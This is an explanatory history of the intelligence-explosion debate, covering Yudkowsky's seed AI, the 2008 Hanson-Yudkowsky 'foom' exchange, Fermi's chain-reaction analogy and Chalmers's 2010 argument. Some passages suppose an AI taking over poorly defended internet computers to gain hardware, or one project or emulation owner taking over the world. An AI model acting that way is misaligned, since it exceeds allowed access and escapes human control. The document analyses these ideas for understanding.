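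In a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that his metaphor for the singularity was the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but it is hard to see in from outside. He called this "difficult rather than impossible", a weaker claim than some of Vinge's. Yudkowsky had already complained in a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that the meaning of "singularity" had shifted from mathematical infinities to black holes, then to the limits of understanding, and back to infinities.

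### Yudkowsky and the seed AI

In September 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that his four-year calculation was meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation (Yudkowsky 1998). He conceded that nothing justified an endless series of doublings, but he also thought the calculation was too pessimistic because it counted gains in speed and ignored gains in intelligence. He expected the singularity within an hour to a year of the first AI with superhuman scientific ability. He thought he could build that AI within five years, given hardware equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He based this five-year estimate mostly on confidence in his own ability.

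That month he also released a half-finished draft of *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), with a section on "seed AIs". A seed AI is a program designed to start the loop. It may begin well below human level, provided it can understand and improve its own code. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) is entirely about seed AIs. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing of 2001.

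Yudkowsky disagreed with Vinge about the easiest route. In another post of September 1998, he argued that improving human brains is a slow cycle with two stages, because enhanced people must develop new technology and then apply it to people, while an AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage. The surgical methods he had in mind needed years of preparation and worked properly only if they began in infancy.

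In a February 2002 post to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement, which includes ordinary learning, from strong self-improvement, in which the process that makes the improvements also gets better. He concluded that experience with weak self-improvement could not show that a seed AI would grow at least exponentially early on, or at most exponentially later. His caution about early growth is easy to overlook because he is known for predicting sudden change. It is consistent with Eurisko, which barely improved itself.

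In 2001 Spike Jones, another member of the Extropians list, described the hard takeoff as perhaps the best-known model of the singularity (Jones 2001). He later wrote that in the hardest version, which he attributed to Yudkowsky and others, an AI writes all the remaining software itself in the last few minutes. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall objected that if people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can presumably build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit.

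### Three schools

In September 2007 Yudkowsky sorted these pictures into three schools, in a post for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims lead to different predictions. The core claims are that advances in technology speed up further advances, that smarter minds would make the future stranger than most science fiction, and that smarter minds could make themselves even smarter.

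| School | Advocates he names | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Kurzweil, John Smart and, tentatively, Alvin Toffler | Technology stays on smooth curves, so people can date the arrival of AI and later milestones in advance |
| Event Horizon | Vinge | The world after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Progress leaves its old curve and surges upward once the improved minds do the improving |

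Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts both other schools. Vinge would object that nobody can predict that far ahead, and Yudkowsky that progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, so Moore's law would greatly underestimate it.

Authors are harder to sort than their claims because one author can make several. In his 1993 essay, Vinge took a date from a hardware trend, described a runaway driven by ever smarter minds, and argued that prediction would fail. Yudkowsky illustrated the failure of prediction with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody could predict without playing as well as it did. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, so someone who can't predict what a superior mind will do may still be able to predict something about the result.

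The strong claim of the intelligence explosion school is that each improvement would set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a hundred initial improvements would grow to a total of a thousand and then stop. If it were 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would bring more than 11,000. This claim supplies the premise about the size of the gains that was missing from Good's argument, but Yudkowsky's post contains no evidence that the average would be above 1.

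## The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky defended the intelligence explosion against Hanson, an economist. They argued on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, in June and then almost daily from mid-November into December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts, along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

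Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent. Their largest disagreement, as Hanson described it, was over the probability that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at less than 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of his and Hanson's predictions, summarizes his posts as using "fast" to mean weeks or hours. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

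### Optimisers that do not rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky built his case on optimisation, by which he meant hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts, for example, would almost never produce a vehicle of any kind. An optimiser is a process that reliably produces such improbable arrangements, as natural selection and human thought do.

Yudkowsky wrote that for billions of years the universe had no optimiser. A star that burned longer than others did not pass on its advantage to the next star. The first molecule that copied itself changed this, because some copies contained errors and a few errors made better copiers. He thought nobody could have foreseen squirrels by extending the trends that existed before that molecule.

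He then distinguished an object level from a meta level. The object level is what the optimiser produces, such as a cat. The meta level is how the optimiser works, which for natural selection is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. Animals became far more complicated while this procedure stayed almost the same. Sexual reproduction was a rare change to the procedure itself.

Human brains are much faster optimisers than natural selection, which needs hundreds of generations to do anything. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But although people have invented writing and science, they have barely changed their own meta level, and they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compared all of history so far to a search that leaps from island to island while "the jumper doesn't change its legs".

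An AI that understood its own code could change it. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that sets out to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary programming task, like writing a chess program. But if the AI uses that method itself, it can install the new version and do all its later work, including improving itself, with a better memory.

Hal Finney, who had questioned Moravec's equations nine years earlier, asked what "better" would mean here. A new method might store more but retrieve it less well, or give better answers more slowly. Finney, a professional programmer, also expected few of the standard algorithms he knew to improve much. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably advanced AI would know what its memory was for and could judge a change by how much it helped the rest of its work. This addresses how to measure improvement, but not Finney's doubt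 that large improvements were possible.

Other readers said that humanity was already improving itself through culture and computers that help design computers. Yudkowsky thought there was an important difference between farming, which fed more inventors, and rewriting the mental machinery that does the inventing. He said people had to accept that this difference existed before they could argue about how much it mattered.

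### Folding the curve

To show what happens when an optimiser works on itself, Yudkowsky used the example of a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total return y grows in a straight line with time t:

y = mt

Here m is the yearly payment. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the return earns a return of its own, and the speed of growth depends on y:

dy/dt = my

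In this second equation, m is a rate of growth, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1. Suppose the bond cost $100. After 30 years, an owner who spent the interest would have received $300, while one who reinvested it every year would have gained about $1,645.

Yudkowsky called this change "folding" the curve in on itself. In his account, a roughly constant process of evolution had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. Roughly constant brains had then improved knowledge exponentially or faster. In a self-improving AI, the end of this chain would feed back into the beginning, because better knowledge would produce a better mind. He thought it would be very odd if growth followed the same curve after that.

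Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could solve such equations to describe a real self-improving AI, whose progress would come in jumps. He drew only the qualitative conclusion that the AI would either stall or foom.

Yudkowsky expected early AIs to stop improving themselves whenever people stopped helping them. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, shows how this could happen. It may become 50% faster by processing its own code, but it can do this only once. Eurisko also stalled after making a few useful changes to its own rules. At some level of ability, however, Yudkowsky expected each improvement to lead to enough others for the process to continue without help, and the AI would then improve rapidly. A steady climb over years or decades would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this possibility an "extremely narrow soft takeoff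 keyhole".

### Brains, hardware and insight

Yudkowsky drew his evidence against steeply diminishing returns from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in roughly five million years. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Since evolution had reached human intelligence by blind search without running into steeply diminishing returns, he saw little reason to expect them for a designer that understood its own work.

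This argument requires knowing how large each step was. Brain volume is measurable, but there is no agreed scale on which the step to *Homo erectus* equals the step to *Homo sapiens*. Selection for intelligence may not have been constant either. Yudkowsky himself thought it might have grown stronger in the last few million years, and if so, steady progress could hide falling returns. One commenter suggested that conditions had favoured intelligence for a time, and that people notice this only because they are the result.

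The evolutionary record also ends at human level, which is about where a self-improving AI would start to matter. Yudkowsky asked why the easy gains should run out just there. This is a good objection to a ceiling near human intelligence, but returns can diminish without a ceiling. He acknowledged one loophole in his argument, since intelligent designers might get diminishing returns where evolution had got accelerating ones.

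Yudkowsky drew a more tentative lesson from the gap between people and chimpanzees, who by his figure share 95% of their DNA. General intelligence may have a threshold, so that a mind becomes far more powerful once the last part is in place. Or one change may have led to another, with better models of other minds leading to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. The first explanation would favour a sudden jump in AI more than the second, but Yudkowsky said the evidence only weakly suggested a threshold.

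Yudkowsky's argument about hardware starts with an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. If 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, which would still be a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky's case for a foom also depended on every later improvement applying to 10,000 times as much hardware, which might be enough to make the process self-sustaining.

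He also thought that enlarging one mind was very different from adding more minds. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees are no substitute for a person. Similarly, a thousand scientists who talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly. If he was right, economic history could be a poor guide to AI, because economies have only been able to add more people, not enlarge their minds.

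Insight was another possible source of jumps. Calculus, for example, made many kinds of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky expected a jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Hanson agreed that some insights apply very widely, but he thought these were few and that most insights helped only with narrow problems.

### Hanson's growth modes

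Hanson also expected growth to become very fast. He saw the past as long periods of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. The jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

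If the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. Hanson gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky objected that the causes of growth would change, as he had when arguing against extending Moore's law. He said he would be "downright indignant" if minds that ran a million times faster than human engineers took over their work and progress did not speed up. He also thought it made no sense to forecast the same doubling time whether the next great invention was a superintelligent AI or a drug that added five IQ points. Hanson answered that his forecast was an estimate for someone who did not yet know what the next great invention would be.

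This disagreement stemmed from a dispute about method. Yudkowsky pointed out that we can predict Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock either by noting that other people who drank it died or by knowing what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method would help with a creature whose body worked differently, and he thought a self-improving AI would be as new to us as such a creature. Hanson replied that people always understand new things through ideas they formed by studying old ones, so they should prefer ideas that have survived a lot of use. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the ideas of growth economics, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own ideas and few others had adopted them.

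Yudkowsky had written that economists treat better technology mostly as something that engineers supply from outside the economy. He withdrew the remark after Hanson and another reader pointed him to a large literature on where innovations come from.

Hanson also tried to test the theory of levels against history. He reasoned that if changes at the meta level matter most, they should coincide with the largest jumps in growth. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals, and found that at most two of them had changed how evolution works. Farming could not have resulted from writing, since few early farmers could write. Industry seemed to result more from networks of specialists than from the scientific way of thinking, which had appeared in many earlier times and places.

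In reply, Yudkowsky said that growth was a poor measure of optimisation. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy and hunt 20% better. If the supply of prey were fixed, the better-designed wolf would replace the old kind, but there would be fewer wolves in total. He added that changes at the meta level are rare, so most of history must consist of other things.

The wolf example is sound. If growth doesn't track optimisation, Hanson's test doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's theory, but the history of growth can't give the theory much support either. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect his ideas to. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only a loose fit because he was asking only easy, qualitative questions. But whether a takeoff would last weeks or decades is a quantitative question.

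Hanson restated his position in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), after Yudkowsky had accused him of relying on "one true analogy" with farming and industry. He denied that any law required the next jump in growth to resemble the last three. But he argued that dozens of influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and the overall rate had risen greatly, suddenly and permanently only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more influence, so he thought it unlikely to cause a foom without some particular reason to think it unusually powerful.

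### Could one project outgrow the world?

In November 2008, Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart foresaw the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even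 at making tools.

Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison bizarre, since a computer mouse does not improve the brain of the person who uses it. He is right about that difference, so the case is weak evidence about a machine that can redesign its own mind, though it is better evidence against the general idea that a short feedback loop and a long head start are enough.

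Hanson mocked the search for a master insight in a 2011 post, *The Betterness Explosion*. In it, someone discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to improve himself and the theory, and soon rules the world. Hanson thought the story was silly because such a theory probably doesn't exist, and he suspected that "intelligence" might likewise be a name for many different abilities.

Hanson expected machine intelligence to come first from brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to behave like the originals. From the trends of the time, he guessed they would take two to six decades. He thought dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first to succeed would have a very expensive emulation and would need to cut its cost, finding large savings at first and then many small ones that were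 harder to get. He could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, and he expected the temptation to start selling emulations to be irresistible.

Hanson also thought the size of a lead depended on how easily innovations leak. Early humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes could not cross from one species to the other. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could watch, copy and trade. In his 2013 post, Hanson observed that the gains had been spread more equally with each of the last three jumps, and he thought better ways of sharing innovations were the main cause of the jumps.

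Yudkowsky answered that AI would restore the old barrier to sharing improvements, because a person cannot install improved AI software in a human brain, just as a chimpanzee could not acquire a human cortex. Hanson replied that other AIs might well be able to use the software, and asked why the improvements would not spread among them.

Whether they spread in time depends on how fast the leader grows. When output doubles every 15 years, a project one year ahead of its rivals is about 5% ahead in output. If output doubled every month, the same project would be ahead by a factor of about 4,000. At the growth rate Hanson himself forecast for the next economy, a one-year lead would therefore be enormous unless copying and trade also sped up. He assumed they would, because he expected a leader to depend on suppliers, customers and many outside innovations, whereas Yudkowsky was thinking of an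 AI that could manage without them.

Shulman found a different route to domination within Hanson's own scenario. Emulations would compete so hard for hardware that most would earn barely enough to keep running. When an employer trained a better worker and copied it, millions of older copies would lose their jobs and cease to exist. Shulman doubted they would accept this peacefully unless their owners had very strong control over them. But an owner with that much control could also use a vast, obedient workforce to take over the world. Hanson replied that hunters could not have foreseen how farming life would work, nor farmers industrial life, and that the groups that adopted the new way had won anyway. That may be a reason to expect such an economy, but it does not show that power within it would be widely shared.

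### Must it stall or foom?

Even if Hanson was wrong about leaks and one AI did improve in isolation, Yudkowsky would still need to show that feedback must lead to either stalling or fooming, and the equation he used to illustrate feedback doesn't show this. One reader commented that the equation's growth rate, m, can take any value, with no line between fast and slow, and asked why Yudkowsky did not estimate it. If m is 0.05 a year, AI doubles in capability about every 14 years. At 0.5 it doubles every 17 months, at 5 every seven weeks, and at 50 every five days. If a soft takeoff means a thousandfold gain in one to 30 years, it occurs for any m between about 0.23 and 6.9.

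Yudkowsky's closest answer to this came in an exchange with another commenter, Phil Goetz. Yudkowsky had said that self-improvement would be too uneven to predict mathematically. Goetz thought that Yudkowsky should then say he did not know what would happen, and could not call a soft takeoff unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that predicting the exact path of an asteroid is different from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought the speeds people would experience as gradual were a small part of the possible range, just as temperatures at which people can live are rare in the universe.

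This reply would be strong if the speed of AI progress were equally likely to take any value in that huge range. Goetz answered that AI starts out tied to the human timescale. People do all the early work, possibly for many years, and even a very capable AI would depend for a time on the human economy for parts. Progress would then start out gradual, and the question is how long that would last.

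The growth exponent p gives a rough idea. Suppose that the first doubling of capability takes a year, a speed within human experience. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings:

| Growth exponent p | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 years |
| 0.7 | 30 years |
| 0.9 | 14 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 3.3 years |

Any exponent from 0.7 to 1.5 gives a takeoff that lasts between three and 30 years, so returns don't have to diminish at exactly the right rate. The threshold at 1 still matters in the long run, because above it a takeoff that starts gradually can end very suddenly. But an AI with p = 0.9 takes only four years longer than one with p = 1 and does not stall, at least within this range.

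Yudkowsky therefore had to rely on his other arguments, such as a sudden gain in hardware or an AI mastering AI theory, to explain how a human pace could become a foom within weeks. These arguments may be right, but they do not follow from feedback alone.

Goetz also questioned the claim that history rules out the necessary diminishing returns. He argued that anyone who keeps studying the same problem needs exponentially more resources to make steady progress, and gave cancer research and faster computer chips as examples. He was willing to call foom probable, but he wanted to see equations with specific numbers before calling it almost inevitable. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts contain no such estimate.

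### The live debate of 2011

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated live in June 2011 at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world", and Hanson argued against it. The motion presupposed an intelligence explosion, so the audience was voting on how local it would be, not on whether AI would improve itself.

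According to Hanson's report of the evening, reproduced in part in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards. Both men lost votes, but Hanson won on the change because he lost seven and Yudkowsky lost 13. According to one commenter, the fall in total votes from 85 to 65 is attributed in the recording of the event to an increase in the number of undecided people. Hanson made little of his win because, in his experience, the contrarian usually wins such debates.

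## The word "foom" and the images behind it

Yudkowsky was using the word "foom" more than a year before the 2008 debate. In his September 2007 post on the three schools, he wrote that the feedback cycle "goes FOOM, like a chain of nuclear fissions gone critical". The word imitates a sound, though readers have often taken it for an acronym. In July 2011 one of them complained, on the LessWrong wiki page about the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, that everyone used the term as if its meaning were obvious. An editor replied that it was shorthand for "a hard takeoff intelligence explosion".

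During the debate, Hanson titled a post "AI Go Foom". The e-book by Hanson and Yudkowsky dates it 10 November 2008, but that must be a mistake, because the post opens by quoting one that Hanson published on 18 November. LessWrong dates the post 19 November. Yudkowsky may have used the word in the November exchange slightly before Hanson did. In a comment under another of Hanson's posts from the 19th, he wrote "Life Go FOOM" about the origin of life, but the e-book doesn't give the time of the comment.

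Neither man explained the word in these posts, which suggests that their readers already knew it. This is weak evidence, because people can understand a word like "bang" or "whoosh" the first time they meet it. Nobody has established who coined "foom", or whether people used it before 2007 on mailing lists such as SL4. *Foom*, a glossary entry by Davis and Francis (2023), credits Yudkowsky and dates the word to the 2000s. His 2007 post is consistent with this but doesn't show that he used the word first.

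### What counts as a foom

The meaning of "foom" was loose even during the debate. In reply to "AI Go Foom", Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving AI's progress would be flat below a certain threshold and "FOOM" above it, which makes a foom the result of self-improvement. Two weeks later he used "AI go FOOM" as another name for a hard takeoff, and said self-improvement was the most important of several possible causes. Hanson titled one of his posts "Emulations Go Foom", although he expected no single project to get far ahead with brain emulations.

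Some LessWrong readers later argued for the narrower meaning. One said that "hard takeoff" describes how sharp the acceleration is, while "foom" also specifies that self-improvement causes it. On this view, if people found a cache of advanced ancient technology and AI suddenly became much more capable as a result, there would be a hard takeoff but no foom.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a later post by a critic, defines foom much more strictly. AI must go from the ability of one person to that of human civilisation within days or hours, and then disempower or destroy humanity. This definition includes the disaster, although an AI might improve that quickly and do no harm.

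Other people use the word for almost any big advance. According to LessWrong's entry *AI Takeoff*, "AI FOOM" is sometimes a casual name for takeoff in general, which the entry says can last decades. The word has also spread beyond AI. The subtitle of a LessWrong post, *The Curve of Capability*, says the universe "has already had its one and only foom".

Suppose that AI went from human level to far beyond it in eight months, and that human engineers did most of the work. People who agreed on every fact about what happened could still disagree about whether to call it a foom. Some would, because it was a hard takeoff. Others would not, because the AI did not improve itself or because eight months is too long.

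One LessWrong commenter kept asking when to start timing a foom, when to stop, and what has to happen in between. Someone had proposed a limit of six weeks, but that means little without a starting point, and people had already been using some kind of AI for fifty years. Another reader suggested starting when a general AI about as intelligent as a bright human goes online. The commenter preferred to speak of degrees of foom, and thought anyone who wanted a yes-or-no answer should say what they were measuring.

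### Complaints about the name

Other readers disliked the name itself. One asked why people always wrote it in capitals and whether there was an alternative that didn't sound like "a sci-fi nerd in need of Ritalin". Another found that the online dictionary Wordnik defines "foom" as the sound of a muffled explosion and wondered why nobody had chosen something louder, such as "boom". A third thought it suited a rapid but harmless expansion, like that of shaving foam.

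A silly name may not stop people from taking an idea seriously. In a later online discussion of this question, one commenter gave "Brexit", "YIMBY" and "junk bonds" as examples of silly names for things that people took seriously anyway.

Researchers mostly use other terms. Ord's August 2026 paper has "intelligence explosion" in its title and "recursive self-improvement" among its keywords, and Chan and Davidson, with their colleagues, also write about intelligence explosions. The nickname survives in popular writing, where the economics writer Noah Smith used "FOOM" in September 2026 when he introduced Naam's sceptical essay. The more sober terms are not always more exact, since "intelligence explosion" can also suggest the smooth exponential growth that Kurzweil predicted.

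### Carrico's criticism

A more serious complaint about the subject's vocabulary came a year before the debate. In *A Superlative Schema* (2007), Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric and a critic of futurism, argued that futurists had borrowed three traditional attributes of God and scaled them down: omniscience to superintelligence, omnipotence to "supercapacitation" (often meaning greatly extended life), and omnibenevolence to superabundance.

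Carrico pointed out that theologians had never reconciled the three original attributes. For example, a being that can do anything would seem unable to know everything in advance. No technology could deliver such powers either, so futurists promised something that sounded more possible. He thought the futurists' words kept the emotional force of the religious ones, but took all their practical meaning from ordinary science, healthcare and public investment. In his view, the promise of transcendence distracted people from those things and from the political struggle over who benefits from them. He called the people who held such hopes a "Robot Cult".

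An anonymous commenter agreed with some of this but objected to the label, arguing that a person could think human-level AI was possible, likely within a century and extremely important for human welfare without behaving like a cult member. The commenter added that present choices depend on forecasts. For example, if medicine might one day extend life enormously, in time for people who are now five but not for people who are now fifty, that affects which deaths it is most important to prevent today. Carrico answered that he had nothing against foresight but wanted forecasts to start from present problems and reflect the many different people with a stake in the outcome.

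The resemblance to religion may help explain why some people find the idea of superintelligence attractive. It is not evidence about how fast AI could improve, because finding an argument about the returns to research consoling does not make the argument stronger or weaker.

The one claim of Carrico's that bears on the dispute is in *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), where he rejected the idea that a marginal subculture could bring about its preferred future by its own efforts. He was replying to Nick Tarleton, who had suggested that general AI and molecular manufacturing might let small groups achieve their goals largely independently of social and political forces. A year later, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the same question of locality. Carrico's view was closer to Hanson's, though Hanson argued from economics.

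### Explosion, takeoff, chain reaction, singularity

Each of the usual images for very fast AI progress comes with assumptions that people may adopt without noticing:

| Image | Speed | Fuel | Limits | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Over in moments | A fixed charge, already in place | Ends when the charge is spent | None after it starts |
| Takeoff | A steep climb from a definite starting point | Carried on board | Levels off at cruising height | A pilot throughout |
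| Chain reaction | Depends on how much each step multiplies and how long it takes | Material that each step helps to set off | Ends when the material runs out or something absorbs the particles | Possible within a narrow margin |
| Singularity | Infinite in the mathematical sense, unspecified in the futurist's | Unspecified | None in the mathematical sense | Unknowable, if prediction fails |

An ordinary explosion uses up its fuel, but in Good's argument each round of improvement produces a better designer, which the next round needs. Easy improvements are the closest thing to a fuel that might run out.

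"Takeoff" is a more reassuring word because it suggests that somebody is flying the plane. It suits a soft takeoff, which gives people time to respond, better than a hard one. Even then, the image suggests a clear moment when the wheels leave the ground, whereas Vinge, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), described a soft takeoff as a transition lasting years, whose exact beginning and end might be debatable.

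The singularity is the least informative of the four images about how progress would happen, because the word describes a point on a curve, or a limit on prediction, without describing how it is reached. The chain reaction is the most informative, because physicists can calculate whether one will grow.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky described a real chain reaction in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), one of his posts in the debate with Hanson. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile of graphite and uranium in layers under the stands of a stadium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes.

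Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, his team gradually withdrew the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. After each early withdrawal, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings.

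A little algebra explains the levelling off. Some uranium atoms split spontaneously, and each of these can start a chain. If k is below 1, the average number of splits in a chain, counting the first, is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

This comes to 100 splits when k is 0.99, 1,000 when it is 0.999, and about 1,667 when it is 0.9994. The radiation therefore settles at a higher level as k approaches 1 from below. Above 1 the sum has no limit. After 5,800 generations, a burst of 1,000 splits dwindles to about 31 splits per generation if k is 0.9994 but grows to about 32,000 if k is 1.0006, a difference in k of little more than a tenth of one percent.

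Yudkowsky wanted to show that a smooth, repetitive process can change its behaviour abruptly. 57 layers behaved very differently from 56. Likewise, if AI improvements trigger further improvements, a small change in how many they trigger could determine whether an AI stalls or keeps improving.

But passing the threshold isn't enough for a foom, which also needs a k well above 1, very short generations, or both. At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes because a generation lasted, on average, about a tenth of a second. If each round of AI improvement took a month and led to 1.0006 times as much improvement in the next, progress per month would take 96 years to double. If k were 1.1, it would take a little over seven months.

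Growth is also only exponential, with a growth exponent of 1, if k and the generation time stay constant. For growth to be faster than exponential, k would have to keep rising or the generations would have to keep getting shorter. Better AI could cause either change, unless diminishing returns outweighed its help.

Yudkowsky acknowledged an important difference between the pile and a self-improving AI. Neutrons are much alike, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same piece of code twice, so it has to invent something new each time. He therefore didn't expect AI to grow at a smooth, calculable rate as the pile did. He thought it might still make sense to estimate an average multiplication factor over many improvements, if they led to others regularly enough.

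The pile is also an example of control. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the margin between a useful reactor and an explosion at about 0.65%. Within that margin, the reaction depends partly on neutrons that emerge after a delay, which gives people time to move the control rods. Fermi knew this and kept the reaction within the margin. The supplement attributes the safe result to his understanding, since the project had few of the usual precautions, and argues that nobody understands AI nearly as well. It also answers the objection that every such process must reach a limit by pointing out that a bullet's speed is limited too, but is still high enough to kill.

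Even Fermi's team misjudged when its pile would reach the threshold. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, the pile worked when it was only partly complete, which showed that estimates from earlier experiments had been too low. The team still had warning because it took measurements during construction, and below the threshold radiation settles at a level that rises as k approaches 1. AI developers have no comparably reliable way to measure how close they are to a threshold.

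One of Yudkowsky's readers thought the story about Fermi supported Hanson's position more than Yudkowsky's. Fermi had used a well-tested theory to make a precise prediction, and in this debate Hanson claimed to have an established theory, while Yudkowsky warned him not to trust it too far. Another reader replied that Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events, which was nothing like Fermi's physics, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that could quantify his own prediction.

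## The argument enters academic philosophy, 2010 to 2014

Until 2010, most debate about an intelligence explosion took place on mailing lists, on blogs and at meetings of enthusiasts. The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, thought academics were wrong to ignore it. His 2010 paper *The Singularity* restated Good's argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

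### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
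4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a person could accept his whole argument and still expect nothing like a foom.

Each step also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban, that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because they would mean the ability itself was missing. Without this limit on what counts as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that there will be AI++ unless something prevents it.

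For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argued that people can usually improve a program they have written or trained. Brain emulation is an exception, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But he expected emulations to help researchers find a method they could extend.

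The third premise is Good's loop. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators, and each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original creators. This growth depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain were only half the previous one, improvement would level off, which Good's stated premises allow.

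Good left out a premise about the size of the gains, which the proportionality thesis supplies. The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. The 49 generations would take 49 years at one a year, or about four years at one a month. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumed that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was that fairly small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing, for example, could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. This is weak support, because Turing built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, and the example doesn't show how much more a designer 10% better than Turing would have achieved. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and Thorstad's *Against the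 singularity hypothesis* later made them central to its criticism of both Chalmers and Bostrom.

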